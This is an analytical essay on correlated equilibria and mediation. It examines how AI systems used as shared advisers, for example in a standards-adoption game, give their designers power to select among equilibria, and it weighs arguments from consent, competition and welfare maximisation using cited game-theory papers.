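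The cue doesn't have to be fair. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* recounts Schelling's case of two opposing commanders who stop their armies at the same prominent place without communicating. One army may end up with more territory only because of where that place is. Schelling argued that rational players would submit even to a cue that discriminates against them, because each knows that the other expects it. B is in this position when a public mediator announces X, because B prefers Y but loses by holding out alone.

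Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* extends the idea to government. It analyses a game between rival claimants and proposes that political institutions are founded on the selection of focal equilibria in a more fundamental game. A focal arbitrator is someone whose ruling the claimants treat as the cue for which equilibrium to play. The arbitrator needs no police, because the claimant who loses the ruling expects the other not to back down, and so backs down. The position is valuable because claimants will pay for a favourable ruling, but it lasts only as long as people expect each other to respect it.

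If A and B both consult the same AI system, and each knows that the other does, its recommendation is an obvious cue for both. This fills a gap in the argument that selection is power, because the company that built the system is then in the arbitrator's position, whether or not it sought to be. The argument is weaker where the parties have a rival cue, such as an industry custom of using Y or a phone call between the two firms.

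### One provider on both sides

Focal power depends on the parties' expectations. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) instead examines what happens when clients simply do what their AI system tells them. Its base game has several roles, like the positions of A and B in the standards game. Clients from a very large population fill the roles and are matched at random into many simultaneous copies of the game. Each client takes instructions from one provider, such as a large language model. A provider knows its own clients' roles and the share of clients in each role that every provider guides, but not which providers guide a given client's opponents.

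Each provider chooses what fraction of its clients in each role should play each action, and its payoff is the total its own clients earn. The game among clients therefore becomes a game among providers, which Shaki and colleagues call the meta-game.

They first find that if every provider guides clients in only one role, the outcomes of the meta-game are exactly the Nash equilibria of the base game. Suppose one company advises all the firms in A's position and another advises all those in B's. The first company's total is proportional to what a single A firm would earn against the same B firms, so the company's best instruction is the one A would have chosen for itself. A provider brings about something new only when some of its clients meet each other in different roles, because only then does it weigh the effect of one client's action on another.

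The model's payoff rule gives a threshold for the standards game. Suppose one provider guides a share s of the firms on each side, and every firm currently adopts Y. The provider's clients earn 3 on one side and 4 on the other, a total of 7s. If it moves all its clients to X, they match only when they meet each other, and the total becomes 12s², which is larger than 7s once s exceeds 7/12, or about 58 per cent. After the move, a smaller provider whose clients are still on Y does better to follow. So a provider with 60 per cent of each side can move the whole market from Y to X, and the payoff of every B firm falls from 4 to 2, including those it doesn't advise.

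Having a large share of the clients doesn't always help a provider's clients. Shaki and colleagues show this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays −2 each, mutual defection pays −4 each, and a lone cooperator gets −5 while the defector gets 0. One provider guides 90 per cent of the clients in each role and another guides 10 per cent. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells all its clients to cooperate and the small one tells all its clients to defect.

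The large provider's clients mostly meet each other, so they benefit from cooperating. They average 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3, compared with −4 if everyone defected. The small provider's clients mostly meet cooperators and average 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4. Shaki and colleagues prove that in any Prisoner's Dilemma of this form, the larger provider's clients do worse than the smaller one's once its share is large enough.

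The effect reverses in the second game, which rewards coordination. Three players each choose 0 or 1, and those who chose the majority action split a prize of 100. Again one provider has 90 per cent of each role and the other has 10 per cent. If both always gave the same instruction, every client would get 33.3. But the large provider could then switch to the opposite number, and its clients would average 36, because they would usually be in the majority and would sometimes leave a rival's client out of the split. Since the small provider wants to match the large one, which wants to differ, each picks 0 or 1 at random. The large provider's clients then average about 34.7 and the small provider's about 21.3. Here too there is a general proof that, in every equilibrium of this game, the provider with the larger share does better for its clients.

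A mid-sized provider can also have a higher average payoff than a larger one. A third game has ten roles and rewards only groups of exactly four players who choose the same action. When three providers guide five, four and one of the roles, their average payoffs are 9.998, 12.25 and 0. The provider with four roles can form a winning group with nobody left over.

These results support the claim that a widely used provider has power, since its choice of instruction changes what both its own clients and its rivals' clients get. They don't show that size lets a provider favour its own side, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the small provider exploits the large one.

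Shaki and colleagues' results depend mostly on two assumptions. The first is that providers maximise their own clients' total payoff, so they have no commercial motive of the kind an information designer might have. The second is that clients obey. The Prisoner's Dilemma result depends heavily on obedience, because a client of the large provider who secretly defected would average −0.4 instead of −2.3. The instruction to cooperate therefore violates the obedience constraint and is not a correlated equilibrium. Obedience is a much less demanding assumption in the coordination game and the standards game, because a client who expects most others to follow the instruction usually gains by following it too.

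Shaki and colleagues defend the assumption with experiments on reliance, including one in which people agreed with a wrong answer from ChatGPT in 9 of 13 cases. But accepting a wrong answer by mistake is different from knowingly passing up a gain. They also present the work as theory, not as a description of current systems.

Their last result is that when providers interact repeatedly and are patient enough, almost any set of average payoffs can persist, provided that each provider gets more than the others could force it down to. Providers see only what clients did, so they cannot tell which provider caused a deviation. In the proof, one provider at a time is therefore put under review and makes random test moves. If behaviour changes by more than that provider could have caused alone, somebody else must be involved, and the provider is cleared. If there are too many unexplained changes,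 the others punish it. Competition among a few providers therefore brings back the original problem, because the providers also have many equilibria and something has to select among them.

### Platforms as go-betweens

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) discuss commercial motives in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. They distinguish a representative, who acts for one party as a lawyer should, from a go-between, who moves between parties. They also ask whose interests an intermediary advances and how far it determines what the parties can do with each other. They describe today's large online platforms as go-betweens that serve themselves and substantially shape the relationships they mediate.

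Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents, meaning AI agents built by these companies or by companies hoping to replace them, to inherit the position and strengthen it. Such an agent could favour the platform's own products or those of vendors that pay for placement, and users who had stopped doing their own research would have fewer chances to notice. It would also learn its user's habits over years, making it harder to leave. They argue that two parties who depend on dealing with each other, and can do so only through a self-interested go-between, are "subject to the arbitrary power of that go-between".

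Beyond the payoff ranges, the word "arbitrary" implies that B's payoff of 3 depends on the designer's continued goodwill. On this view, a designer that sets p = 0.5 today and could set it to 1 tomorrow has the same power on both days, even if it is kind.

This position paper draws its evidence from how platforms have behaved in search, shopping and social media, and argues from incentives that the concern extends to agents. Kapoor and colleagues address the objections that vendors might block platform agents, that users might prefer these agents for their convenience, and that companies building agents loyal to their users would later face the same temptations. They reply that even a partial risk justifies moving towards loyal agents, and they ask for public access to capable models, open standards that let agents from different makers work together, and rules that keep platforms from shutting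 rivals out. Their main disagreement with the opposing view is over how much being able to leave already protects users.

Kapoor and colleagues propose agent advocates, each of which acts only for its user. If A and B each had one, no single company would stand between them. In the standards game, however, this would leave the firms in the same position as Shaki and colleagues' one-role providers, with only the Nash equilibria of the original game and no way to know which one to expect. They could end up in the mixed equilibrium, where they fail to match more often than not. Kapoor and colleagues accept that advocates would still need a matchmaking service, which the advocates would monitor and could abandon for a better one. That service could prevent mismatches by announcing X or Y to both advocates, but whoever ran it would be setting p.

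## The view that consent and competition leave the designer little power

On the opposing view, the designer of a matchmaking service that sets p for A and B has little power, because the service can't make either firm listen to it. Suppose it sets p = 1, the efficient setting that is worst for B. The mediator announces X, and B adopts X because that gives it 2 rather than 0. Nobody has threatened B, and B still gets more than the 1.33 it would expect in the mixed equilibrium. If B dislikes the terms, it can stop consulting the mediator, telephone A, or switch to another company's system, so a designer that wants to keep its customers has to offer terms they like. On this view, the designer takes nothing from B by choosing not to give it more.

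This argument's claim about consent fails at a specific step, and its claim about competition holds only for some kinds of advice.

### Obeying a recommendation and agreeing to take part

The obedience constraint at p = 1 compares B's two actions after B has heard X, assuming that A will also adopt X. It doesn't compare p = 1 with p = 0, where B would get 4, or with having no mediator. B can therefore obey every recommendation and still prefer a different p or no mediator.

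Agreeing to take part is a separate test. It compares B's payoff under the mediator with B's disagreement point, the payoff B gets if the parties don't agree on an outcome. In the standards game, the result of this test depends on what the firms would have done without the mediator.

| What happens without a mediator | A expects | B expects | Values of p that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 2.31 | 1.33 | 0 to 1 |
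| Both adopt Y 80% of the time and mismatch otherwise | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Both adopt X half the time and both adopt Y otherwise | 6.5 | 3 | 0.5 only |
| Both always adopt Y | 3 | 4 | 0 only |

The consent argument is most plausible in the first row, because both firms gain from any mediator that gets them to match, but the designer also has the most latitude there. In the last two rows, the firms already match every time, so the mediator adds nothing and real consent leaves the designer no choice. Parties that need a mediator more would accept a wider range of terms.

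However, B can't always get its disagreement payoff by leaving. Suppose both firms would adopt Y without a mediator, but A now follows a mediator with p = 1. If B leaves alone, A still adopts X, and B's best reply is still X, which gives it a payoff of 2. B gets its disagreement payoff of 4 only if A leaves too, and A would lose 7 by leaving.

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, describe the kind of exit that is open to B. They study an intermediary that acts for the players and cannot punish anyone who opts out. A player who opts out picks one fixed action while the intermediary carries on as before for everybody else. If no player gains by doing this, the outcome is a coarse correlated equilibrium:

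$$\sum_{a} \mu(a)\,u_i(a) \;\ge\; \sum_{a} \mu(a)\,u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every fixed action } a_i'.$$

If B stays, it expects 4 − 2p. If it opts out, it expects 2p from always adopting X or 4(1 − p) from always adopting Y. Neither of these is negative and they add up to 4 − 2p, so B does not gain by opting out, whatever p is.

In any game, if a player does at least as well by obeying each recommendation as by switching to a given action, she also does at least as well by obeying all of them as by always playing that action. Every correlated equilibrium is therefore also a coarse correlated equilibrium. A party's freedom to leave the mediator on its own thus gives it no protection beyond its existing freedom to disobey.

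Players may agree in advance to a plan that they would not follow after hearing their recommendations, as Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg show with rock-paper-scissors. An intermediary could pick rock, paper or scissors at random and tell both players to play it, so that every round is a draw. A player who has to decide before hearing the pick expects a payoff of 0 whether she takes part or plays any fixed action, so she has no reason to refuse. But if she heard "rock" first, she would know that the other player had rock too, and she would play paper.

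### How much harm an obedient mediator can do

*The Price of Mediation* (Bradonjić, Ercal and colleagues, 2014) measures how much harm an inept or self-serving mediator can do while everyone still obeys it. The measure divides the players' total payoff in the worst correlated equilibrium by their total payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium. A ratio of 1 means that the worst mediator does no more damage than the worst equilibrium without one. For the game of Chicken at the crossing, the ratio is 4.5/5.4, or 0.83.

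With two players, two actions each and no negative payoffs, the ratio is always above 2/3 but can be arbitrarily close to it. If the game has costs instead of payoffs, the mediator can almost, but not quite, double the total cost.

In larger games, there is no limit on how much worse a correlated equilibrium can be than every Nash equilibrium. In one of Bradonjić and colleagues' examples, two players have three actions each and want to minimize their costs. Both have zero cost in the only Nash equilibrium, but in one correlated equilibrium their combined cost averages 3.6. Neither player can lower their expected cost by disobeying alone, because the other would still be following the mediator. If both ignored the mediator and played the Nash equilibrium, their costs would be zero.

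With three players, a mediator can lower the total payoff far below that of every Nash equilibrium, even if each player has only two actions. For example, suppose a bystander earns a very large amount M whenever two drivers both stop. In every Nash equilibrium, the drivers both stop at least a quarter of the time, so the total payoff is at least M/4. A mediator can recommend actions so that they never both stop, and everyone will still follow its recommendations. The total payoff is then 5, however large M is.

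The worst mediator can do less harm in some games. When players choose among machines and each machine's cost rises linearly with its number of users, the ratio is exactly 1. If costs rise at a slowing rate, the worst mediator can at most quadruple the total cost. But if they rise at an increasing rate, the harm can grow exponentially with the number of players.

The measure is lenient because it assumes that, without a mediator, the players would end up in their worst Nash equilibrium. It also doesn't account for how the players divide the total. In the standards game, where both firms do worst in the mixed Nash equilibrium, the price of mediation is 1 and the mediator looks harmless, however unevenly it splits the gains.

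### The formal case for competition

Even if a player cannot escape a bad mediator alone, a rival provider might offer a better one. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove a result of this kind for one user and several providers. The user must choose an action a, and the best choice depends on a fact y that she doesn't know. Each provider has information about y and its own preferences about what she does. The providers commit to rules for how their systems converse, and the user, knowing these rules, gets the best advice she can from the systems.

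No provider needs to share the user's aims. The theorem instead assumes that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs comes close to hers. If u is her payoff, U_i is provider i's, and the weights w_i are non-negative and add up to 1, then for every action and every fact

$$\Bigl|\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\Bigr| \le \varepsilon,$$

where c is a constant and ε is the size of the error. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults systems that drug companies have built. Each company wants patients to do well and also wants to sell its own drug. If one company's extra gain from a sale is always another's loss, these biases cancel in the average, and ε is 0.

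The theorem compares the user's payoff with the payoff she would get from a provider that fully shared her aims. It assumes that she would respond to that ideal provider's advice in the same way whichever provider gave it. This assumption holds, for example, when the advice tells her the best action outright. Her payoff in any Nash equilibrium among the providers is then within 2ε of the ideal payoff.

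The proof starts from the equilibrium condition that no provider gains by switching to the ideal rule. The switch therefore doesn't raise the weighted average of the providers' payoffs. Apart from the constant, that average is within ε of the user's payoff both before and after the switch, so the switch could raise her payoff by at most 2ε. She would get at least the ideal payoff after the switch, so she must already have been within 2ε of it.

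Collina and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a user who tries all the providers and then uses only the best one. This result does not require the earlier assumption that it makes no difference which provider gives the ideal advice.

They also tested how plausible the averaging assumption is. In one experiment, a language model with a hand-written prompt stood in for the human, and a hundred rephrasings of the prompt stood in for imperfect providers. Across 1,000 ethical scenarios, the best weighted combination of the rephrasings matched the "human" substantially better than any single one did. This supports the assumption for providers that share a goal and err in different ways, but companies that share a commercial interest may all err in the same direction.

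With many users, the result depends on whether providers can treat them differently. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each provider's payoff is a sum of parts, one per user, and that each user's payoff is close to a weighted combination of the providers' parts for her. If providers can give each user a different system, every user gets close to the payoff that an ideal provider could give her using only the information those providers have in common. A provider can then improve its offer to one user without changing what other users see.

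If every provider must offer the same system to all users, the guarantee can fail completely. In Collina and colleagues' example, two users each try to guess a fact that both providers know. Each provider gains a little if one user guesses correctly and more if the other user makes no guess. Because both users see the same system, helping one means helping the other, so both providers stay silent. The users get almost nothing, although they could have had a payoff close to 1. A guarantee returns under the stronger assumption that each provider's own payoff is close to a weighted sum of the users' payoffs, provided that each provider can reveal everything it knows. Even then, adding one user whom a provider would rather keep ignorant can destroy the guarantee for the existing users.

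### When users have to coordinate

In both of these models, a user's payoff depends only on her own action and the facts. In the standards game, B's payoff also depends on A's action, so the argument for competition fails.

Suppose both firms use a mediator with p = 1 and a rival offers one with p = 0. If B switches alone, it hears Y while A adopts X, so it gets 0 if it follows the new advice. The rival would also have to win over A, whose payoff would fall from 10 to 3. Raising p always helps A and hurts B, so even if the firms could switch together, one of them would refuse any change in p unless the other could pay it enough.

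Treating A's choice as one of the facts that B is uncertain about doesn't help, because the facts in Collina and colleagues' models come from a fixed distribution that no provider can influence, while A's choice depends on what A's own provider recommends.

The incumbent's lead is easier to see in a larger market. Suppose many A firms and B firms meet at random and all of them currently adopt X. A B firm gains by moving to Y only once more than a third of the A firms have moved, because 4 times the share that has moved must exceed 2 times the share that hasn't. An A firm gains only once more than 10/13 (77 per cent) of the B firms have moved. A new provider that favours Y would need to pass both thresholds before its clients had reason to stay. This fits Shaki and colleagues' finding that a larger provider's clients do better in coordination games.

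Competition can still discourage waste. If a seller of converters kept the firms in the mixed equilibrium, a rival offering p = 0.5 would more than double both firms' payoffs, so both would agree to switch.

Competition can also correct biased information, such as the regulator's test in Bergemann and Morris's banking example. If there were a second adviser, and the average of its interests and the regulator's matched the depositor's, Collina and colleagues' theorem implies that the depositor would get his full-information payoff in every equilibrium. Competition therefore works well against a provider that misleads B about what each standard is worth, but it does little about one that tells B the truth and picks X.

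### Whether people choose the help that pays them most

The case for competition also assumes that users can tell which provider serves them best and will choose it. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence on this, because it offered people different forms of help from the same language model. In the study, 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that each player valued differently. In one game, an Advisor suggested each move; in another, a Coach commented on moves that players had already planned; and in the third, a Delegate could make the move itself. Players could ignore the help on any turn.

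Afterwards, 44.0 per cent said they would choose the Advisor if they played again, 19.3 per cent chose the Delegate, 15.2 per cent chose the Coach, and 21.4 per cent wanted no AI help. Yet groups with the Delegate did best, capturing about 62 per cent of the largest possible gains from trade. Groups with the Advisor captured 54 per cent, as did groups of people without AI in an earlier study. People who preferred the Advisor often said they wanted to stay in control, and they sent its proposed offers unaltered only 70.6 per cent of the time.

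The evidence that people chose badly is weak, though. The Delegate's advantage over the groups without AI is not statistically significant after correction for testing three kinds of help (adjusted p = 0.10). Participants also played only one game with each kind of help, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately didn't tell them that the system outperformed people.

Another result complicates the idea that users reward the provider that helps them. In the Delegate games, players who never used the Delegate to make an offer earned slightly more on average than those who did, 0.218 against 0.201 on the study's scale. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the Delegate's larger and more generous offers, which benefited whoever received them. The difference between these non-users and people in groups without AI is again not significant after correction. But if these spillovers are real, a person who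 compares her own earnings with and without the Delegate will miss part of its benefit to the group.

### Games with a single outcome

The designer has the least power in games where a mediator can bring about only one outcome. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg work out exactly when this happens, including when the mediator can direct all the other players to punish anyone who refuses to delegate. Such a mediator can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what she could guarantee herself against hostile opponents. Usually a great many outcomes meet this condition, but in some games only one does.

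The small game below is of this kind.

| | Player 2 stays | Player 2 switches |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stays | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Player 1 switches | 1, 2 | 3, 0 |

Each player can guarantee a payoff of 2 by staying. If both stay, the payoffs add up to 4, and in every other cell they add up to 3. Any plan that ever departs from both staying therefore has an average total below 4, so at least one player expects less than 2 and refuses to delegate. Staying isn't always player 1's best reply, since she would rather switch if player 2 switched, but the guarantee and the lower total in every other cell are enough for the result. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that, after rescaling each player's payoffs, every game with a single outcome under this strongest kind of intermediary has the same structure.

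In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves, and a mediator that can punish defection can sustain it.

When an intermediary cannot punish, more games have only one possible outcome, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg show that the same holds for a broad class of two-player contests, such as research races and lawsuits, in which each side spends effort to win a prize. If such a contest has a Nash equilibrium in which each side would strictly lose by changing its effort alone, that equilibrium is the only possible outcome. In such a contest, a shared adviser that cannot punish could not get both sides to save money by easing off.

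A regulator can also change a game's payoffs so that only one outcome is left. In the standards game, a fine of 4 on A for adopting Y would make X A's best choice whatever B did, so B would adopt X too. A mediator that only gives recommendations could then select no other outcome, and A would never pay the fine. A mediator able to punish A for refusing to delegate could still have both firms adopt Y up to 10/11 of the time, because A would expect at least the 0 it can guarantee itself by adopting X. A fine of 3 on B for adopting X would instead leave both firms on Y, so the regulator's choice of which firm to threaten would decide whether the payoffs were (10, 2) or (3, 4).

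## The view that the mediator should maximise total welfare

The regulator's two possible fines lead to different totals. If both firms adopt X, they get 12 between them, and if both adopt Y, they get 7. Another view, welfare maximisation, is that the designer, or whoever else is choosing, should pick the equilibrium with the largest sum of payoffs, however the parties share it.

### Why the sum appeals

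A designer can state the rule in one line. It requires no judgement about what each party deserves and, unlike a bargaining rule, doesn't depend on what the parties would have got without a mediator. It also never selects an equilibrium when another available one would give one party more and nobody less, because the other would have a higher total. A designer bound by the rule couldn't keep the firms in the mixed equilibrium to sell them converters. It also couldn't let one delegator exploit the other half the time in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, because that cut the total from 4 to 3.5.

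The rule can also benefit everyone over time, including those who lose in a particular game. Suppose two firms meet in many standards games, and a coin toss determines each time which of them is in A's position. Each firm averages (10 + 2)/2 = 6 per game with p = 1 and 3.5 with p = 0, so both would choose p = 1 before the toss.

The coin doesn't have to be fair. A firm that plays as A in a share r of the games averages 2 + 8r with p = 1 and 4 − r with p = 0, so it gains from the welfare rule whenever r is above 2/9 (about 22 per cent). The threshold is the same if the alternative is any other p, because the payoffs are linear in p.

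This argument fails for a firm that is always in B's position. Over 100 games it gets 200 with p = 1 and would have got 400 with p = 0, so repetition only adds to its loss. This seems likely to happen with standards, since a firm that has built its products around Y will probably still prefer Y next year.

Payments could make the argument work. If A paid B 3 after both had adopted X, the payoffs would be (7, 5), which is better for both than (3, 4). But a mediator that only recommends actions can't transfer money, and once B has adopted X, A has no reason to pay. The designer would need a way to bind A to the payment beforehand.

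### The rule as a linear programme

The designer's problem is to find the distribution μ that solves

$$\max_{\mu}\;\sum_{a}\mu(a)\sum_{i}u_i(a)$$

subject to the obedience constraints, with every μ(a) at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1. The objective is linear in μ, like the constraints, so this is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.

In the standards game, total welfare is 12 × P(X, X) + 7 × P(Y, Y), which is highest at one of the five corners listed earlier. The total is 12 if both firms always adopt X, 7 if both always adopt Y, 3.64 at the mixed Nash equilibrium, and 3.94 and 7.47 at the other two corners. A mediator that maximises total welfare therefore sets p = 1, which gives A its best payoff and gives B its worst payoff in any efficient outcome.

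At the crossing, the same programme gives the scheme that tells both drivers to wait 3/7 of the time. The drivers share the total welfare of 12.86 equally only because their positions are interchangeable.

### Large games with short descriptions

The linear programme has one variable for each joint action. With two actions per player, that means 4 variables for two players, about a million for 20, and more than a quadrillion for 50. Yet many large games have short descriptions. In a traffic game, for example, it may be enough to know how each road's travel time depends on the number of drivers on it.

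*Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (Barman and Ligett, 2015) proves that, for games described in this compact way, even finding an equilibrium with higher total welfare than the worst one is NP-hard. A fast general method for doing so would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. The result covers both correlated and coarse correlated equilibria.

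Their proof starts from a game with n players in which it is NP-hard to tell whether any joint action gives a total payoff of at least T. They change the payoffs so that every player gets an equal share of the total, then give each player an extra, safe action. If only one player plays safe, that player gets T/n and the others get 0. If several play safe, each of them gets a smaller fixed amount and the rest get 0.

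Everyone playing safe is the worst equilibrium, because any player can secure that smaller amount by playing safe. In any better equilibrium, the players sometimes use the original actions. They will stick to these only if their equal shares average at least the T/n that each could get by switching to safe. A better equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the original game has a joint action with a total payoff of at least T, so anyone who could find such an equilibrium quickly could also solve the original problem quickly.

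The same construction shows that it is NP-hard to find an equilibrium that is better for the worst-off player than the worst equilibrium, or to find any efficient equilibrium, so a designer can't avoid the difficulty by switching to either of these goals. But these are worst-case results about whole families of games, and some families are easier. Barman and Ligett give a fast method for finding approximate correlated equilibria with nearly the highest total welfare in games where each player's payoff depends only on her own action and a short summary of everybody's actions. Markets in which firms compete on quantity are one example.

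*On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) shows that in games with several moves, the difficulty of maximising total welfare depends on when the mediator gives its recommendations. The paper considers the problem of deciding whether any equilibrium has total welfare above a given threshold. If the mediator recommends one move at a time, the problem is NP-complete for games with many players and chance events. If it gives each player a complete plan at the start, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder. In one of the paper's constructions, the best equilibrium of a fairly small game must mix exponentially many combinations of plans.

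Finding any correlated equilibrium can be hard, even without trying to maximise welfare. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) shows that when one player's choices restrict what the others may do, finding a correlated equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for approximate equilibria of manageable size in games where players choose from continuous, many-dimensional sets.

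Players who learn by repeated play won't reliably find the best equilibrium either, even in a small game. *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning*, by Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024), considers two players with n actions each, who adjust their strategies until neither would have done better by always playing one fixed action. A linear programme quickly finds the best coarse correlated equilibrium of such a game, but the learners need roughly n rounds to get close to it unless they can solve NP-hard problems.

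In a large game, a designer who tells the mediator to maximise welfare may therefore not get the equilibrium with the highest welfare. The mediator will run some approximate method that settles on one equilibrium among many, and the parties will find it hard to check whether a better one existed.

### Comparing one party's payoff with another's

Dividing all of A's payoffs in the standards game by 5 makes matching on X worth 2 to A and matching on Y worth 0.6, while B's payoffs stay the same. Both sides of each of A's obedience constraints shrink by the same factor, so the set of correlated equilibria doesn't change. A also makes the same choices between any two lotteries, but the welfare rule now selects a different equilibrium.

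| A's payoffs divided by | Total payoff | p that maximises the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 5p | 1 |
| 3.5 | 4.86 | any |
| 5 | 4.6 − 0.6p | 0 |

In game theory, payoffs normally represent only how a player ranks outcomes and lotteries over them, and every version of A's payoffs in the table represents the same preferences. Adding A's payoffs to B's also requires a judgement of how much a unit for A matters compared with a unit for B, which a designer can't infer from the parties' behaviour. Here the choice of unit decides whether B gets 2 or 4.

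The objection is weaker when the payoffs are profits, because dollars are a common unit and dividing one firm's profits by 5 would misstate them. Even then, the designer has to assume that a dollar matters equally to both firms, which is doubtful if A is a large company and B might go bankrupt. When the parties are people and the payoffs include time, health or standing, there is no common unit. Any party that supplies its own numbers also has a reason to inflate them.

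### When the totals tie

The middle row of the table shows a second weakness. Every p gives the same total, so the rule doesn't choose between them. Ties also arise in less contrived games. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) discusses one in a version of the crossing where a driver makes progress only by going while the other waits. The mixed Nash equilibrium is very poor, because each driver goes with probability 1/11 and both wait 100 times out of 121.

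The two equilibria in which the same driver always goes both have the highest total, and so does every lottery between them. Welfare maximisation therefore allows a mediator to give one driver the right of way every time, or to alternate equally. Something else has to settle the choice, and it may be a detail of the software. If the mediator solves a linear programme by the simplex method, it stops at a corner of the set of solutions, where the same driver always goes. Which driver that is can depend on the order in which the programmer listed the actions.

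Two tie-breaks from the technical literature pick the most spread-out distribution. Maximum-entropy selection maximises −Σ μ(a) log μ(a), and maximum-Gini selection maximises 1 − Σ μ(a)². Both quantities are largest when all joint actions are equally likely. Both are also strictly concave, so each has a single maximum over any convex set of equilibria, which breaks the tie. In the traffic game, maximising either one over the equilibria with the highest total welfare gives each driver the right of way half the time.

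Marris and colleagues proposed the Gini version because it is easier to compute than maximum entropy and always gives a unique answer. They also prove that, unlike the welfare rule, it gives the same answer when a player's payoffs are rescaled. They wanted to train game-playing agents that perform well against many opponents, and spreading the probability helps with that. None of these reasons concerns how the players should share the gains.

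The standards game illustrates the difference. Suppose the designer breaks the tie in the middle row with either function, and both firms' software lists X twice, under two names that work together. This gives four ways to match on X and one way to match on Y, so the most spread-out distribution puts p at 0.8 instead of 0.5, even though the firms' interests have not changed.

Without the welfare rule, maximum-Gini selection is also wasteful. Applied to all the correlated equilibria of the standards game, it recommends (X, X) and (X, Y) 28 per cent of the time each, (Y, Y) 34 per cent of the time and (Y, X) 10 per cent. The firms fail to match in 38 per cent of cases, and their expected payoffs are 3.82 for A and 1.91 for B. Both would do better with p = 0.25, which gives them 4.75 and 3.5.

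### Mediators trained on total payoff

Recent systems learn to select equilibria instead of solving a linear programme. *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games*, by Liu, Riemer and colleagues, is about language-model agents that play the same game repeatedly. Without intervention, such agents often settle on an equilibrium with low total welfare. Liu and colleagues add a controller that decides when to intervene, and they train it by reinforcement learning with welfare as its only reward. The controller has no access to the agents' internals.

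They built two versions. One, meant for social dilemmas, uses PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that can credit an intervention with effects several rounds later. The other learns only from the immediate reward and suits games in which each round already gives a clear result. In classical matrix games, the PPO version did significantly better than never intervening and than always intervening. It matched mid-ranking mediators with hand-written rules, although Rossiello and Subramaniam (2026), who also summarise the system, add that it did significantly worse than the best rule-based mediator in one game. Both versions learned not to intervene where the agents already coordinated well.

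The main weakness was that a controller trained with one wording of the agents' prompts did poorly with others. One of the test games was price competition between firms. If welfare were defined as the firms' total profits, the controller would be rewarded for helping them form a cartel.

Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026), in *Phi-Actor-Critic*, come closer to the linear programme. Their method trains several agents together to maximise

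$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_i Q_i\Bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{M}_i \le \delta \;\text{ for every agent } i.$$

Here Q_i is agent i's expected future reward and 𝓜_i measures its regret, how much it could have gained by swapping its action for another. The limit δ on regret acts as the obedience constraint with some slack. A neural network predicts the regrets, and whenever an agent's regret exceeds δ, training increases the penalty on that regret.

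Lee and colleagues tested the method on Harvest, a simulated orchard where apples regrow according to how many apples remain nearby, so that greedy picking ruins the supply. Over five runs, their agents collected 134.33 in total, 15 per cent more than the 116.55 for MAPPO, a standard method that trains agents on reward alone. But the rewards were less equal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.26 for the new method against 0.18 for MAPPO. This coefficient measures inequality, is 0 when everyone gets the same, and is unrelated to the Gini selection above. On an index that multiplies the total by one minus the coefficient, the new method scored 99.41 and MAPPO 95.48. That gap is smaller than the variation between MAPPO's runs (7.60), so it is not clear that the new method did better once inequality counts.

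At an equilibrium, an agent that always yields can have zero regret. When both firms adopt X, for example, B gets its worst efficient payoff but can't gain by switching. Lee and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue that limiting each agent's regret also promotes fairness because an agent that always yields would have high regret. A limit on regret can prevent recommendations that B would disobey, but it can't prevent p = 1.

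The same techniques may or may not serve the parties, depending on the objective that the designer gives the mediator. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026), the mediator starts without knowing the agents' payoffs. It learns about them by making recommendations, offering payments and observing the outcomes, and it steers the agents to the equilibrium that is best for the mediator itself. Its average payments over T rounds shrink roughly in proportion to T^(−1/8), so steering costs less per round the longer it runs.

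### A floor for everyone who delegates

A designer can keep the sum as the goal and still protect each party from losing. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021) do this with a delegation mediator in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*. Each player submits an action a_i and says whether she delegates. If D is the set of players who delegate, and it has at least two members, the mediator replaces their actions by solving

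$$\max_{a'}\;\sum_{i\in D}u_i(a')\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_i(a')\ge u_i(a)\;\text{ for every } i\in D,$$

while everyone outside D plays what they submitted. No delegator can end up with less than the submitted actions would have given her.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 2, two players who delegate and submit "defect" both end up cooperating. If one submits "cooperate" and the other "defect", the mediator changes nothing, because every alternative would leave the defector worse off. Delegating an action is never worse than playing it oneself in two-player games, but this isn't always true with more players.

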